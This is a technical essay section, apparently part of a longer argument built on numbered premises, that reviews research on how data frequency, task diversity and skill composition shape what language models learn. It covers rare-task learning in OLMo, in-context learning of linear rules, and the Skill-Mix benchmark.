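*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models of up to 176 billion parameters answered more accurately when the count was higher, and the researchers found evidence that the relation was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models of that time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about the rarest facts competitively. Letting a model look up documents reduced the problem.

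*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found a similar pattern in models trained on images and text. Each equal gain in accuracy on a concept required multiplying the number of examples. On average, the models were much less accurate on concepts that never occurred in the data than on those that did.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo, an open language model, through six stages of training. The link between a fact's frequency in the training data and the model's ability to recall it appeared early, grew stronger with training and held across languages. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) used OLMo's internal representations and output probabilities to estimate how often terms occurred in its training data. The method also worked on another model without any information about that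 model's data.

Results for rare words are mixed. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that a larger vocabulary lowers a model's loss mainly on common words. Enlarging the model had a similar effect, so average loss can fall with little improvement on rare words. But *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compared models trained on 10 million and 100 million words, and found that the models trained on more text handled rare words better, even when those words occurred the same number of times in both collections. The researchers think the larger collection made the models better at using context. If so, common material helps with rare material, an effect the simple skill model leaves out.

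### Thirty-two tasks in a narrow space

Counting can't fully separate a task's frequency from its other properties, since rare facts may also be obscure or hard. Huang and colleagues controlled both frequency and difficulty in an artificial setting with 32 tasks. Each input was a list of 1,024 random numbers, and each task was to compute certain weighted sums of them, called features. No two tasks shared a feature. A feature's strength, $\lambda$, is the amount of variation in the correct answers that it accounts for.

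The network compressed the input into a smaller list of numbers, whose length is the width of the model. It used a separate set of weights for each task to compute the answer from that list. Every model could learn any single task reasonably well when that was the only task. The tasks competed only because they shared the compressed list.

Huang and colleagues proved that a model of a given width does best by keeping the features with the highest utility:

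$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\lambda_{k,j}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the frequency of task $k$, and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the strength of its $j$-th feature. A model of width 10 keeps only the ten features with the largest products $\pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$.

Suppose there are only two tasks, with frequencies of 0.95 and 0.05, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The table shows what each extra unit of width adds.

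| Width | Feature added | Frequency × strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First feature of the common task | 0.95 |
| 2 | Second feature of the common task | 0.2375 |
| 3 | Third feature of the common task | 0.1056 |
| 4 | Fourth feature of the common task | 0.0594 |
| 5 | First feature of the rare task | 0.05 |
| 6 | Fifth feature of the common task | 0.038 |

A model of width 4 learns nothing of the rare task, because learning even the fourth feature of the common task reduces the average loss more than learning the rare task's first feature. At width 5, the model learns that first feature, which accounts for about 61% of the variation in the rare task's answers. It learns the second feature only at width 10 and the third at width 16.

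The width-4 model can represent four features of the rare task and would learn them if it trained on nothing else, so it fails to learn the rare task because of the data mixture. Making the rare task more frequent can also substitute for extra width. If its frequency rises from 5% to 6%, its first feature is worth 0.06, slightly more than the common task's fourth, and the width-4 model learns that feature.

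When Huang and colleagues trained networks on the 32 tasks, the losses closely matched these predictions. Wider models learned rarer tasks, including in runs where the rarest task made up 0.25% of the examples. Training for a million steps instead of 100,000 didn't improve performance on the tasks that had been left out. Frequency alone didn't always determine the order. When the researchers made some tasks more complex than others, a strong feature of a rare task sometimes came before a weak feature of a common one.

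### Forgetting between examples

The utility rule describes where training should end up. Huang and colleagues also asked how a model can reach that point when it rarely sees the task. Each example of a rare task pushes the weights in a useful direction, but the common examples that follow may push them back before the next rare example appears.

In the simplest case, two tasks compete for a single unit, which is already mostly devoted to the common task. After a rare example, $G$ updates from the common task reduce what the unit has retained of the rare one to about

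$$e^{-2\eta G}$$

of its earlier amount, where $\eta$ is the size of each training step. With $\eta=0.001$, about 82% survives 100 common updates but only 8% survives 1,280. In a wider model, the common task soon has all the units it needs. Its errors become small, so its updates become weak and overwrite less.

To test this, the researchers withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied many examples of it at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow models forgot what they had learned from each burst before the next one, while wide models retained some of it and built on it. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorising a few examples can be a step towards learning the general rule, because the model retains those examples until more arrive.

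### Two invented tasks in real text

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with about 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in two tasks that almost certainly don't occur in such text. For both, they picked 100 tokens at random and gave each a secret value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, a third token shows whether the first token's value is smaller than the second's. In "resort zebrafish pony", for example, "pony" means "resort" has a smaller value than "zebrafish". In the addition task, the third token's value is the sum of the first two tokens' values, starting again from 0 after 99.

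Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers kept half of them for testing. A model that only memorised the training pairs would have to guess on the rest. To do better, it has to work out the order of the tokens or a way to add them. The tasks' frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10<sup>-3</sup> to 2.4 × 10<sup>-8</sup>. A task at the lowest frequency appears once in every ten batches, so a full training run contains only about 5,000 examples of it.

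The larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than the smaller ones and answered the held-out pairs correctly. The addition task was harder, and only larger models that saw it at higher frequencies went from memorising pairs to adding correctly. The evidence for very rare tasks therefore comes mainly from the comparison task.

Model size mattered most when the task was rare. At comparison frequencies between 2.4 × 10<sup>-6</sup> and 2.4 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, models of different sizes with the same loss on ordinary text had roughly the same loss on the task, though larger models reached a given loss sooner. At 2.4 × 10<sup>-7</sup>, or one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another. Larger models did better on the task than smaller ones with the same loss on ordinary text, and also did better for the same amount of computing. Two models can therefore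 have the same average loss but different abilities.

The researchers also found signs that ordinary text interfered less with learning the task in the larger model. When they supplied the same number of comparison examples in bursts further apart, the models learned less. In the billion-parameter model, updates from ordinary text were almost unrelated to the direction that would improve comparison. In the 20-million-parameter model, those updates often lined up with that direction or against it, which obscured the task's signal. The researchers also found the secret order of the tokens along a single direction inside a trained model. Moving a token along that direction changed the model's answer as expected in 96% of tests, so the model was using the order and not just storing it.

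Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test larger language models or models trained for much longer than usual, and that they chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text. Much rarer tasks might behave differently. The researchers present their explanation as an addition to others, such as larger models learning more from each example. No OLMo run could test the claim that a small model would fail even with unlimited data, so the evidence for it comes from the artificial setting and the scaling law.

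### Tasks with a frequency of zero

These results support premise 4 in a limited form. Larger models trained on more data learn rarer tasks among those that occur in the data, though each step toward rarer tasks takes a larger increase in scale than the last. Developers can sometimes reduce the scale needed for a task they care about by adding examples of it, but only if they know which task it is.

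In the artificial setting, scale doesn't help a model learn a task that is absent from the training data. If a task's frequency is zero, all its features have zero utility, and no width is large enough to include them. Michaud and colleagues' model leads to the same conclusion, because a skill with no examples never reaches the minimum number needed to learn it. The held-out pairs in the OLMo experiment don't contradict this, because they were new cases of a task the models had practised. They are evidence that the models learned a rule, not that they learned an unseen task.

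Both models leave out what tasks may have in common. Huang and colleagues deliberately gave each task its own features. If two tasks use the same feature, its utilities for them add up, so a model may learn the feature from the common task and already have it for the rare one. In the two-task example, if the first feature were the same for both tasks, even a model of width 1 would keep it. A task that never occurs in training could benefit in the same way. The model would still need to learn how to use the feature for the new task, because the artificial network learns that separately from each task's examples. A language model might get this information from the prompt. Whether it can do so for an unseen task depends on the range of tasks in its training data and on how much the new task shares with them.

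## When training on some tasks yields new ones of the same kind

A model may be able to do a task that wasn't in its training data if the task is similar enough to the training tasks. The first half of premise 5 concerns new tasks of a familiar kind, such as a formula of a known form with new coefficients. This is hard to test on internet text, because nobody can list all the tasks in it or be sure that a particular one is missing. Researchers therefore train small transformers on artificial tasks, where they know the whole task space.

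### Tasks as linear rules

In the usual setup, which Garg and others introduced in 2022, each task is a list of coefficients $w$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $y$:

$$y=w\cdot x+\text{noise}$$

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the coefficients are 2 and −1. The prompt might show that (1, 0) gives 2 and (0, 1) gives −1, then end with the new input (3, 1). The correct continuation is 5. The prompt doesn't include the coefficients, so the model has to work them out from the examples. Without noise, it normally needs as many examples as there are coefficients.

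The training sequences have the same form as these prompts, and each uses a single rule. The model predicts every output from the examples before it. Because the outputs are numbers rather than tokens, training minimises the squared error instead of the cross-entropy. To test the model, the researchers fix its weights and give it prompts with rules it never saw in training.

This is a favourable test for the manifold argument, because the task space is smooth by design.

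### A threshold number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked how many rules a model must be trained on before it can handle new ones. Each rule had eight coefficients, and each prompt held up to 16 noisy examples. They drew $M$ rules from a bell-shaped distribution, trained a transformer only on those, and tested it on new rules from the same distribution.

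They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. One of them assumes that the rule in the prompt must be one of the $M$ training rules. It averages those rules, giving the most weight to the ones that fit the examples:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto e^{-E_i/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Here $E_i$ is the total squared error of rule $i$ on the examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, which was 0.25. If one rule's total error is 2 higher than another's, it gets about 2% of the other's weight. This predictor has the lowest possible error on the training rules.

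The other predictor uses ridge regression, a standard statistical method that needs no list of rules. It picks the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_j (y_j-w\cdot x_j)^2+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The second term discourages large coefficients. Ridge regression has the lowest possible error on new rules from the full distribution.

With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer behaved like the first predictor, doing very well on the training rules and poorly on new ones. As the number of training rules increased, its error on new rules approached that of ridge regression well before the first predictor's did.

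Training on more sequences had opposite effects on either side of a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Just below the threshold, more sequences per rule made the transformer less like ridge regression and worse at new rules. Above it, more sequences made the transformer more like ridge regression, although the set of rules stayed the same.

The models did not need training rules that densely covered the space of possible rules, because they had learned a procedure that works for any linear rule. With eight coefficients, 32,768 rules are too few to fill a grid with four values per coefficient. With 32 coefficients, the threshold was about 65,500 rules, whereas a grid with two values per coefficient would have 4.3 billion points. The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients, while the number of grid points grows exponentially.

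Raventós and colleagues also tested rules halfway between pairs of training rules. A model trained on 32 rules did no better on these rules than the predictor that averages training rules. A model trained on 1,024 rules did better, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

A transformer above the threshold doesn't reach the lowest possible training loss. A predictor that uses only the training rules does, so a training method that minimised the loss perfectly would have produced a model that was worse at new tasks. Success on new tasks in this experiment therefore depended on something besides the loss, such as a bias towards simpler solutions.

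### Why a model memorises or generalises

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, developed a quantitative theory of this preference. They compared a memorising predictor, which is limited to the training tasks, with a generalising predictor, which allows for every task in the distribution they came from. The memorising predictor has a lower training loss but needs a longer program, because it stores every training task. The generalising predictor's program stays about the same length however many training tasks there are.

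In the theory, a transformer's output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs. The weights depend on the log-odds of the memorising predictor:

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-C$$

Here $N$ is the amount of training and $\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss. $C$ is a penalty for the memorising predictor's extra length, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data of both predictors. When $\eta$ is negative, the model mostly generalises. As training continues, the first term grows and the model may come to mostly memorise.

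Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three constants for each kind of task. In regression, the theory then accounted for about 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions. It also worked well for two kinds of task with discrete answers. In one, the model sees a series of draws from an urn with fixed proportions of different kinds of ball and predicts the next ball. This task is much closer to next-token prediction than regression is.

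According to the theory, a model trained on a moderate number of tasks may generalise at first and later lose that ability, as happens in practice. Adding tasks delays this decline because it makes the list longer, which increases $C$, and makes the two predictors more alike, which reduces $\Delta L$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, halving $\Delta L$ would quadruple the training needed before memorising took over.

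The two teams disagree about what happens with many tasks. Raventós and colleagues reported that a transformer above the threshold only gets closer to the general method. In the urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues saw models drift slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. They add that this drift could take so long that a model would in effect never lose its ability to generalise. If models do drift this way, the threshold depends partly on how long training lasts, although Raventós and colleagues found no change when they trained small models four times as long.

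Larger models don't always generalise more. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, and when Raventós and colleagues enlarged the smaller of their models, it needed a greater variety of training tasks before it generalised. A larger network can learn rarer tasks, as in the OLMo experiments, but it can also memorise more tasks individually. It may therefore need more varied training before it uses the general method instead.

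### Leaving the cap

New rules drawn from the training distribution are a mild test. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, removed a whole region of the task space from training. Each rule was a vector of ten coefficients with length 1, and so a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. They chose one point as the pole and drew the training rules only from a cap around it. They measured the cap by its half-angle, the angle from the pole to the edge, so 90 degrees gives half the sphere and 180 degrees gives all of it.

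The researchers trained twelve models, one for each cap half-angle from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15. They tested each model on rules from narrow bands between the pole and the opposite side of the sphere, using prompts with 50 examples. Without noise, models trained on caps smaller than about 120 degrees did well on new rules inside the cap, but their errors grew outside it. Models trained on caps of about 120 degrees or more did about equally well everywhere on the sphere. With noise of variance 0.25, this change came at about 135 degrees.

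The threshold stayed near 120 degrees for models with two, three and ten layers, and for rules with as few as three coefficients, but it changed with the kind of task. It was about 135 degrees when the model had to classify inputs instead of predicting a number. When each task was a small nonlinear network, it was about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how the researchers sampled the network's parameters.

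The variety of inputs mattered too. When the rules came from the whole sphere but the inputs came only from a cap, a less clear threshold appeared at about 105 degrees.

To separate the number of rules from the size of the cap, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models. They combined the twelve half-angles with ten numbers of rules, from 4 to 2,048, and trained four models for each combination. The models fell into three regimes:

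| Training rules | New rules inside the cap | Rules on the opposite side |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Fails | Fails |
| Enough, but from a small cap | Succeeds | Fails |
| Enough, from a large cap | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The boundaries between these regimes depended on both the number of rules and the size of the cap. The number of rules that was enough for a small cap could be too few for a large one, where they lie further apart. Learning the general method requires both many rules and a wide enough cap, so adding more rules from a small cap doesn't make up for the missing variety.

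### Why an ideal Bayesian would stay inside

A Bayesian predictor starts with a probability for each rule and multiplies it by how well that rule explains the examples in the prompt. If the starting probabilities match training on a cap, every rule outside the cap starts with a probability of zero, and multiplying keeps it at zero whatever examples the prompt contains.

To minimise squared error, the predictor then averages the rules that remain possible. This average lies on the cap or inside the sphere, between the cap and the flat plane through the cap's edge. Goddard and colleagues say that it must lie on the cap, but the average of several points on a curved surface is usually below the surface.

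For a cap of 120 degrees, the plane is halfway between the centre of the sphere and the point opposite the pole. If the correct rule is that opposite point, the ideal predictor's coefficients are at least 0.5 away from the correct ones however many examples it receives, so its squared error is at least 0.25. Goddard and colleagues divided squared errors on the far side by 4, the largest possible value, and counted a score below 0.01 as success. The ideal predictor would score at least 0.06 and fail, while the trained transformers passed.

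The transformers can do better outside the cap because training doesn't turn them into the ideal predictor. With more than ten examples and no noise, ordinary regression finds any linear rule exactly, inside or outside the cap. Knowing the cap helps mainly with shorter prompts, where several rules still fit the examples. Models trained on small caps beat ordinary regression on short prompts but failed elsewhere. As the cap grows, this advantage shrinks, and specialising lowers the training loss by less.

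### How much of the sphere was missing

A cap of 120 degrees sounds like two thirds of the task space, but in ten dimensions it is much more. The share of the sphere within an angle $\phi$ of the pole is

$$\frac{\int_0^{\phi}\sin^{8}\theta\,d\theta}{\int_0^{\pi}\sin^{8}\theta\,d\theta}$$

because the band at angle $\theta$ has a size proportional to $\sin^8\theta$. Nearly all of the sphere is close to the equator, so a cap that extends well past the equator covers almost everything.

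| Half-angle | Share of the sphere in 10 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 90° | 50% |
| 105° | 77.9% |
| 120° | 94.1% |
| 135° | 99.3% |

So the successful models without noise had trained on rules from about 94% of the task space and had to extend what they learned to the other 6%. With noise, the part they hadn't trained on was under 1%. The next smaller cap in the experiment covered 78% of the sphere, which wasn't enough.

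But the share doesn't fully measure difficulty. The opposite pole is 60 degrees from the nearest training rule, so these tests include rules far from any in training. In three dimensions, a cap of 120 degrees covers only 75% of the sphere, and the models still succeeded at about that angle.

The training data also covered the negative of every missing rule, which has the same coefficients with opposite signs. If a rule lies outside a cap of 120 degrees, its negative lies well inside, and the negative gives the same answers with opposite signs. The models did succeed in an unseen region, but this is much weaker evidence for premise 5 than success on tasks with no such relation to the training data.

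### Which directions the training tasks cover

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) offered an explanation of why models can succeed outside their training distribution in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. Their mathematical model is a single attention layer without the exponential weights of ordinary attention. They proved that it can handle any rule in the span of its training rules, meaning any rule made by scaling training rules and adding them together.

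Suppose some training rules use only the first and second inputs, and others use only the second and third. The model can then handle a rule that uses the first and third, even though no training rule combined them, but not one that uses a fourth input. Its error grows with the angle between the new rule and the span of the training rules. Consistent with this, Hill and others (2025), cited by Goddard and colleagues, found that transformers failed on rules at right angles to those in training.

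The span can't fully explain the cap experiment, since the rules in even a 15-degree cap span all ten dimensions. The simplified model also has a symmetry that an ordinary transformer has to learn. In the form that Kwon and colleagues analyse, reversing the sign of every output in the prompt reverses the sign of the prediction, so the model does exactly as well on a rule's negative as on the rule itself. Goddard and colleagues' transformers, by contrast, failed on the negatives of their training rules when the cap was small.

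Directions can also be present in the training data but rare or weak. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived a formula for the effect of such a mismatch, again for a simplified attention layer. They describe the variety of tasks with a matrix $C$, which records how much the coefficients vary in each direction. A simple measure of mismatch, which they use to explain their more complicated one, is

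$$\frac{1}{d}\,\text{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,C_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of coefficients and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal.

For example, suppose rules have two coefficients, whose variances in training are 1.8 and 0.2. If the test rules vary only in the first coefficient, with a variance of 2, the mismatch is about 0.56. If they vary only in the second, with the same variance, the mismatch is 5, nine times as high, even though both test sets lie within the span of the training rules.

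The full measure also accounts for the number of training tasks, prompt length and noise. Letey and colleagues report that it predicts the performance of ordinary transformers on linear rules too. Adding training tasks reduces the error when the test tasks match them well, but can increase it when the match is poor, because the model adapts more closely to the directions that dominate its training. The number of tasks is therefore a poor measure of task diversity without a measure of how the tasks differ.

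### Halfway between a line and a wave

All these experiments used one family of functions at a time, mostly linear rules. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on a mixture of several families and then tested them on functions outside those families.

Transformers did well at choosing between families of rules they had seen in training. In one experiment, half the training sequences used linear rules with 20 non-zero coefficients, and the other half used rules in which only two of the 20 were non-zero. The trained transformer did nearly as well on each family as a model trained only on that family. It also handled rules with between two and 20 non-zero coefficients. Models trained on only one of these families did badly on the other, even though both consist of linear rules.

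The results were different for a model trained on straight lines and waves. It could continue either one from examples, but its predictions were erratic when the researchers averaged the heights of a line and a wave and gave it points from the resulting curve. It did reasonably well only when the line or the wave made up most of the curve.

The model also failed at extreme frequencies. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of the billion training functions had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled fairly rare frequencies well, but failed at those that were almost absent from training.

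Being between two known tasks helped only when one procedure worked for all the tasks between them. Raventós and colleagues' models succeeded at midpoints because the midpoint between two linear rules is another linear rule, so regression works on it unchanged. The average of a line and a wave is also geometrically halfway between two known tasks, so the manifold argument would suggest that the model should handle it. But this average is neither a line nor a wave, so neither of the methods the model had learned applies.

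The experiment doesn't show that transformers can never generalize across families, because its training data contained about a billion different lines and waves but only two families. If a threshold applies to families as it does to rules, two may be far too few. A closer parallel to Raventós and colleagues' experiment would increase the number of families and test the model on one left out of training. Some results suggest that learning one family can help a transformer learn others. Kwon and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that a transformer learns several families faster together than one at a time.

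Goddard and colleagues discussed these failures in their 2025 paper. They pointed out that when they trained models on linear rules, they also tested them on linear rules, whereas Yadlowsky and colleagues changed the kind of relation between inputs and outputs from training to testing. They suggested that success depends on the type of change as well as on task diversity.

### How other tasks in the data affect a prompt

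When a model answers correctly after a few examples, it may have retrieved a task it already knew or learned a new one from the prompt. In either case, the result depends on the other tasks in its training data. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, proved this for prompts that resemble the training data. If a model has reached the lowest possible loss, its probability for the next token $x$ after a text $s$ is

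$$p(x\mid s)=\frac{\sum_c q_c\,P_c(s,x)}{\sum_c q_c\,P_c(s)}$$

Here $q_c$ is the frequency of source $c$ in the training data, and $P_c$ is the probability of a text under that source. A source could be a task, an author or a genre. The formula includes every source, so changing one can alter the model's performance on another.

Suppose, for example, that a model's training sequences come equally often from three coins, which land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. The model is then given flips of the fair coin. Before the first flip, it predicts heads with a probability of 50%, which is correct, and its expected loss is 1 bit. If the first flip is heads, the third coin becomes more likely and the prediction rises to 58%. The expected loss on the next flip is now about 1.02 bits, so seeing the first flip has made the prediction worse. The model can identify the fair coin only after more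 flips. If it had trained on the fair coin alone, its loss would have stayed at 1 bit.

Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on such coins, and the losses rose and fell as predicted. Their proof explains why a good predictor has to adapt to its context. It doesn't cover tasks that none of the training sources produce, which they leave to later work.

### Retrieving a task or learning one

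Language models can show the same early rise in error. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) explains it with a mathematical model in which tasks form groups. Examples in a prompt change how likely each group is, which amounts to retrieving a known kind of task, and shift the estimate of the task within each group, which amounts to learning. With few examples, the choice of group matters most. Misleading early examples can lead the model to the wrong group, and correcting the mistake takes more examples.

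Suppose one group has rules close to $y=x$, with inputs around 1, and another has rules close to $y=-x$, with inputs around −1. If a prompt uses the rule $y=x$ with inputs around −1, its inputs match the second group even though its outputs follow a rule from the first. After enough examples, the model fits the actual rule whichever group it started from.

Changing the labels in a prompt's examples can help show whether a model is retrieving a task it already knows or learning it from the prompt. Min and others (2022) found that language models often classified texts almost as well when the examples had random labels. Those labels couldn't have taught the models the task, so the models must have recognised it from something else, such as the topic or the format. Pan and others (2023) instead replaced meaningful labels with abstract ones, such as 0 and 1, but assigned them correctly. Performance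 improved with larger models and more examples, as one would expect if the models were learning from the prompt.

Lin and Lee predicted that random labels would hurt performance more in long prompts, because the model would eventually fit them. They observed this with Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Llama 2 and GPT-4. Earlier studies had missed the effect because they used too few examples. The same language model can therefore retrieve a task it already knows when the prompt is short and learn from the examples when it is longer, so a correct answer after a few examples is weak evidence that the model has learned anything new.

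### What linear rules can say about language

The experiments with linear rules show that a next-step predictor can learn a procedure that works on unseen tasks, rather than only recalling or averaging the tasks in its training data. A finite set of training tasks can be enough, even one far too small for a dense map. This supports premise 5 for tasks that share a procedure.

The thresholds themselves don't carry over to language. Nobody knows how many coefficients a space of language tasks would need, or what an angle of 120 degrees would mean there. Raventós and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to divide text into tasks and measure their diversity. Ordinary text also contains few examples like the prompts in these experiments, where every pair follows the same rule.

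The difference between numbers and tokens may also matter. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to repeat their experiment on lines and waves by sorting the numbers into bins and treating each bin as a token, but they couldn't get the loss to fall much. The urn experiments succeeded with discrete symbols, so the general method can work with tokens, though inferring the proportions of balls in an urn is much simpler than most language tasks.

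Below the threshold, training for longer on the same few tasks made models worse at new ones. If language models behave the same way, a developer who adds a lot of text containing the same tasks could lower the loss without making the model better at unfamiliar tasks, and might even make it worse at them. We don't know whether current language models are above such a threshold, and the answer may differ between kinds of task. For example, a model could have seen enough kinds of letters to write a new one in any tone, but too few kinds of puzzles to solve one with new rules.

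Direct evidence from language is less encouraging than the cap experiment. Kwon and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which in-context learning generally succeeded only on language data similar to the training data. Yadlowsky and colleagues similarly suggested, based on their own experiments, that the in-context abilities of large models may come more from the coverage of their training data than from a built-in tendency to generalise. If so, premise 5 can make up for little of what the record lacks, and the argument depends more on premise 6.

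## Whether known skills combine into new tasks

A new task can also be a new combination of familiar skills, such as translating a recipe while converting its measurements and leaving out the nuts. According to the second half of premise 5, a model that has learned each skill can combine them even if its training data contains no example of that combination.

### More combinations than texts

Taken five at a time, 1,000 skills give

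$$\binom{1000}{5}=\frac{1000\cdot 999\cdot 998\cdot 997\cdot 996}{5\cdot 4\cdot 3\cdot 2\cdot 1}\approx 8.25\times 10^{12}$$

combinations. Ten trillion tokens of text, cut into paragraphs of 100 tokens, make 100 billion paragraphs. If each paragraph used exactly five of the skills, and no two used the same five, they would still contain only about 1.2% of the combinations. A 1,001st skill would add another 41 billion. A model that had to see each combination could never keep up, but a model that can combine whatever it knows would need to learn only the one new skill. Composition could therefore give much wider task coverage than a dense sample of tasks.

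### From lower loss to combined skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argued that models get better at combining skills as their loss falls. They treat language as a huge collection of short texts, each of which takes $k$ randomly chosen skills to understand. In one of their examples, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To understand the sentence, a reader has to resolve the pronoun, follow the word "because" and know something about demonstrations. Arora and Goyal imagine testing a model with multiple-choice questions about each text, and assume that mistakes on these questions closely track the excess loss, the part of the loss above the entropy of the text.

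A low error rate overall doesn't guarantee a low error rate on each skill, because the mistakes could all fall on texts that need the same few skills. Random mixing limits how far they can pile up in this way. Let $\theta$ be the share of texts on which the model makes a mistake. Arora and Goyal's theorem guarantees that at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the skills have an error rate of at most $\beta\theta$ if

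$$k\,\theta\,D(\beta\alpha\,\|\,\alpha)>H(\theta)$$

Here $H(\theta)$ is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability $\theta$, and $D(p\,\|\,\alpha)$ measures how far a coin with probability $p$ is from one with probability $\alpha$. The right side reflects the number of ways to choose which texts contain mistakes. The left side reflects how unlikely random mixing is to concentrate so many of those texts in a small group of skills. If each text uses eight skills and the model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, at least 80% of the skills have an error rate below about 31%. With 16 skills per text, the limit falls to about 24%.

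Arora and Goyal extend the result from single skills to pairs by joining the texts two by two. If a larger model makes mistakes on only 5% of texts, at most 10% of the joined texts contain a mistake. Each joined text uses $2k$ skills, which one can treat as $k$ random pairs. The theorem then gives the same guarantee for pairs that it gave for single skills. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, increasing parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the excess loss, so each tenfold increase doubles the number of skills the model can combine. In their illustration, a model trained on 10<sup>10</sup> tokens is good at each of 10,000 skills. A model trained on 10<sup>13</sup> tokens would then be good at most of the possible sets of eight skills, of which there are more than 10<sup>27</sup>.

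But the theory doesn't explain how a network combines skills. It takes the scaling law as given, so it assumes that loss keeps falling on new texts, nearly all of which contain new combinations. When unrelated texts are joined, a model can also get credit for a pair of skills that never interact. Arora and Goyal add that their guarantee covers only texts from the same distribution as the training data, and that a model may fail to learn many combinations. Writers don't mix skills at random, and the combinations they rarely use add little to the loss, as rare tasks do.

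### Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a test called *Skill-Mix*. They chose 101 language skills described on Wikipedia, such as metaphor and red herring (an irrelevant distraction), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. A model receives $k$ random skills and a topic, and has to write a sensible text on that topic that uses all the skills in at most $k-1$ sentences. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to do this with four skills.

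GPT-4 graded the answers, and each combination counted as a success if any of three attempts got full marks. In a stricter version, the researchers left out the 17 most common skills, and an answer got no points for any skill it mentioned by name.

| Model, share of combinations with full marks | 2 skills | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
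| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |

Yu and colleagues then estimated how many of the combinations could have occurred in training. In a public collection of web text, a skill from the stricter version appeared in at most 1.44% of sentences on average and a topic in at most 0.22%, and the collection had at most 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of texts with a given topic and five given skills is at most

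$$0.0144^5\times 0.0022\times 5\times 10^{10}\approx 0.07$$

So no more than about 7% of the combinations had ever appeared, but GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination that had appeared, more than a third of its successes were on new ones. With six skills, no more than about 0.1% of the combinations had appeared and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all of its successes were on new ones.

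The researchers checked independence only for pairs of skills, and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data. If that data were ten times larger than the public collection, the argument would fail for five skills but still hold for six. A bigger weakness is that the skills hardly have to interact. The sentence limit forces at least two skills into one sentence, but a writer can often put a metaphor in one sentence and a red herring in the next. The models had also been post-trained, so their scores don't isolate the effect of next-token prediction.

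A later experiment suggests that models can learn a general ability to combine skills. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models on short texts that used one, two or three skills. The models then got better at combining four or five skills, including skills from categories absent from the fine-tuning texts.

### From D tasks to D<sup>T</sup> tasks

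Skills have to interact when each one works on the result of the one before. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, studied tasks that are chains of $T$ steps, with $D$ possible operations at each step. Ten operations and five steps make $10^5$, or 100,000, tasks. They proved that a suitable learner can identify any of the $D^T$ tasks from examples, with an error probability of at most 2%, after training on

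$$D\ln(100DT)$$

randomly chosen tasks. In this example, that is 86.

The 86 tasks are enough because the learner only has to see each operation once at each step. A random task has a one in ten chance of using a particular operation at a particular step, so the probability that none of the 86 tasks does is $0.9^{86}$, or about 0.012%. With 50 pairs of operation and step, the chance of missing at least one is below 0.6%. The prompt for a new task then only needs enough worked examples to identify the operation at each step.

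The theorem has strict conditions. Both the training data and the prompt must include the result of every step, and different operations must give distinguishable results. The learner also needs a finite list of candidate operations and unlimited examples of each training task. The learner in the proof is a statistical procedure, so Abedsoltan and colleagues ran experiments to test whether transformers can do something similar.

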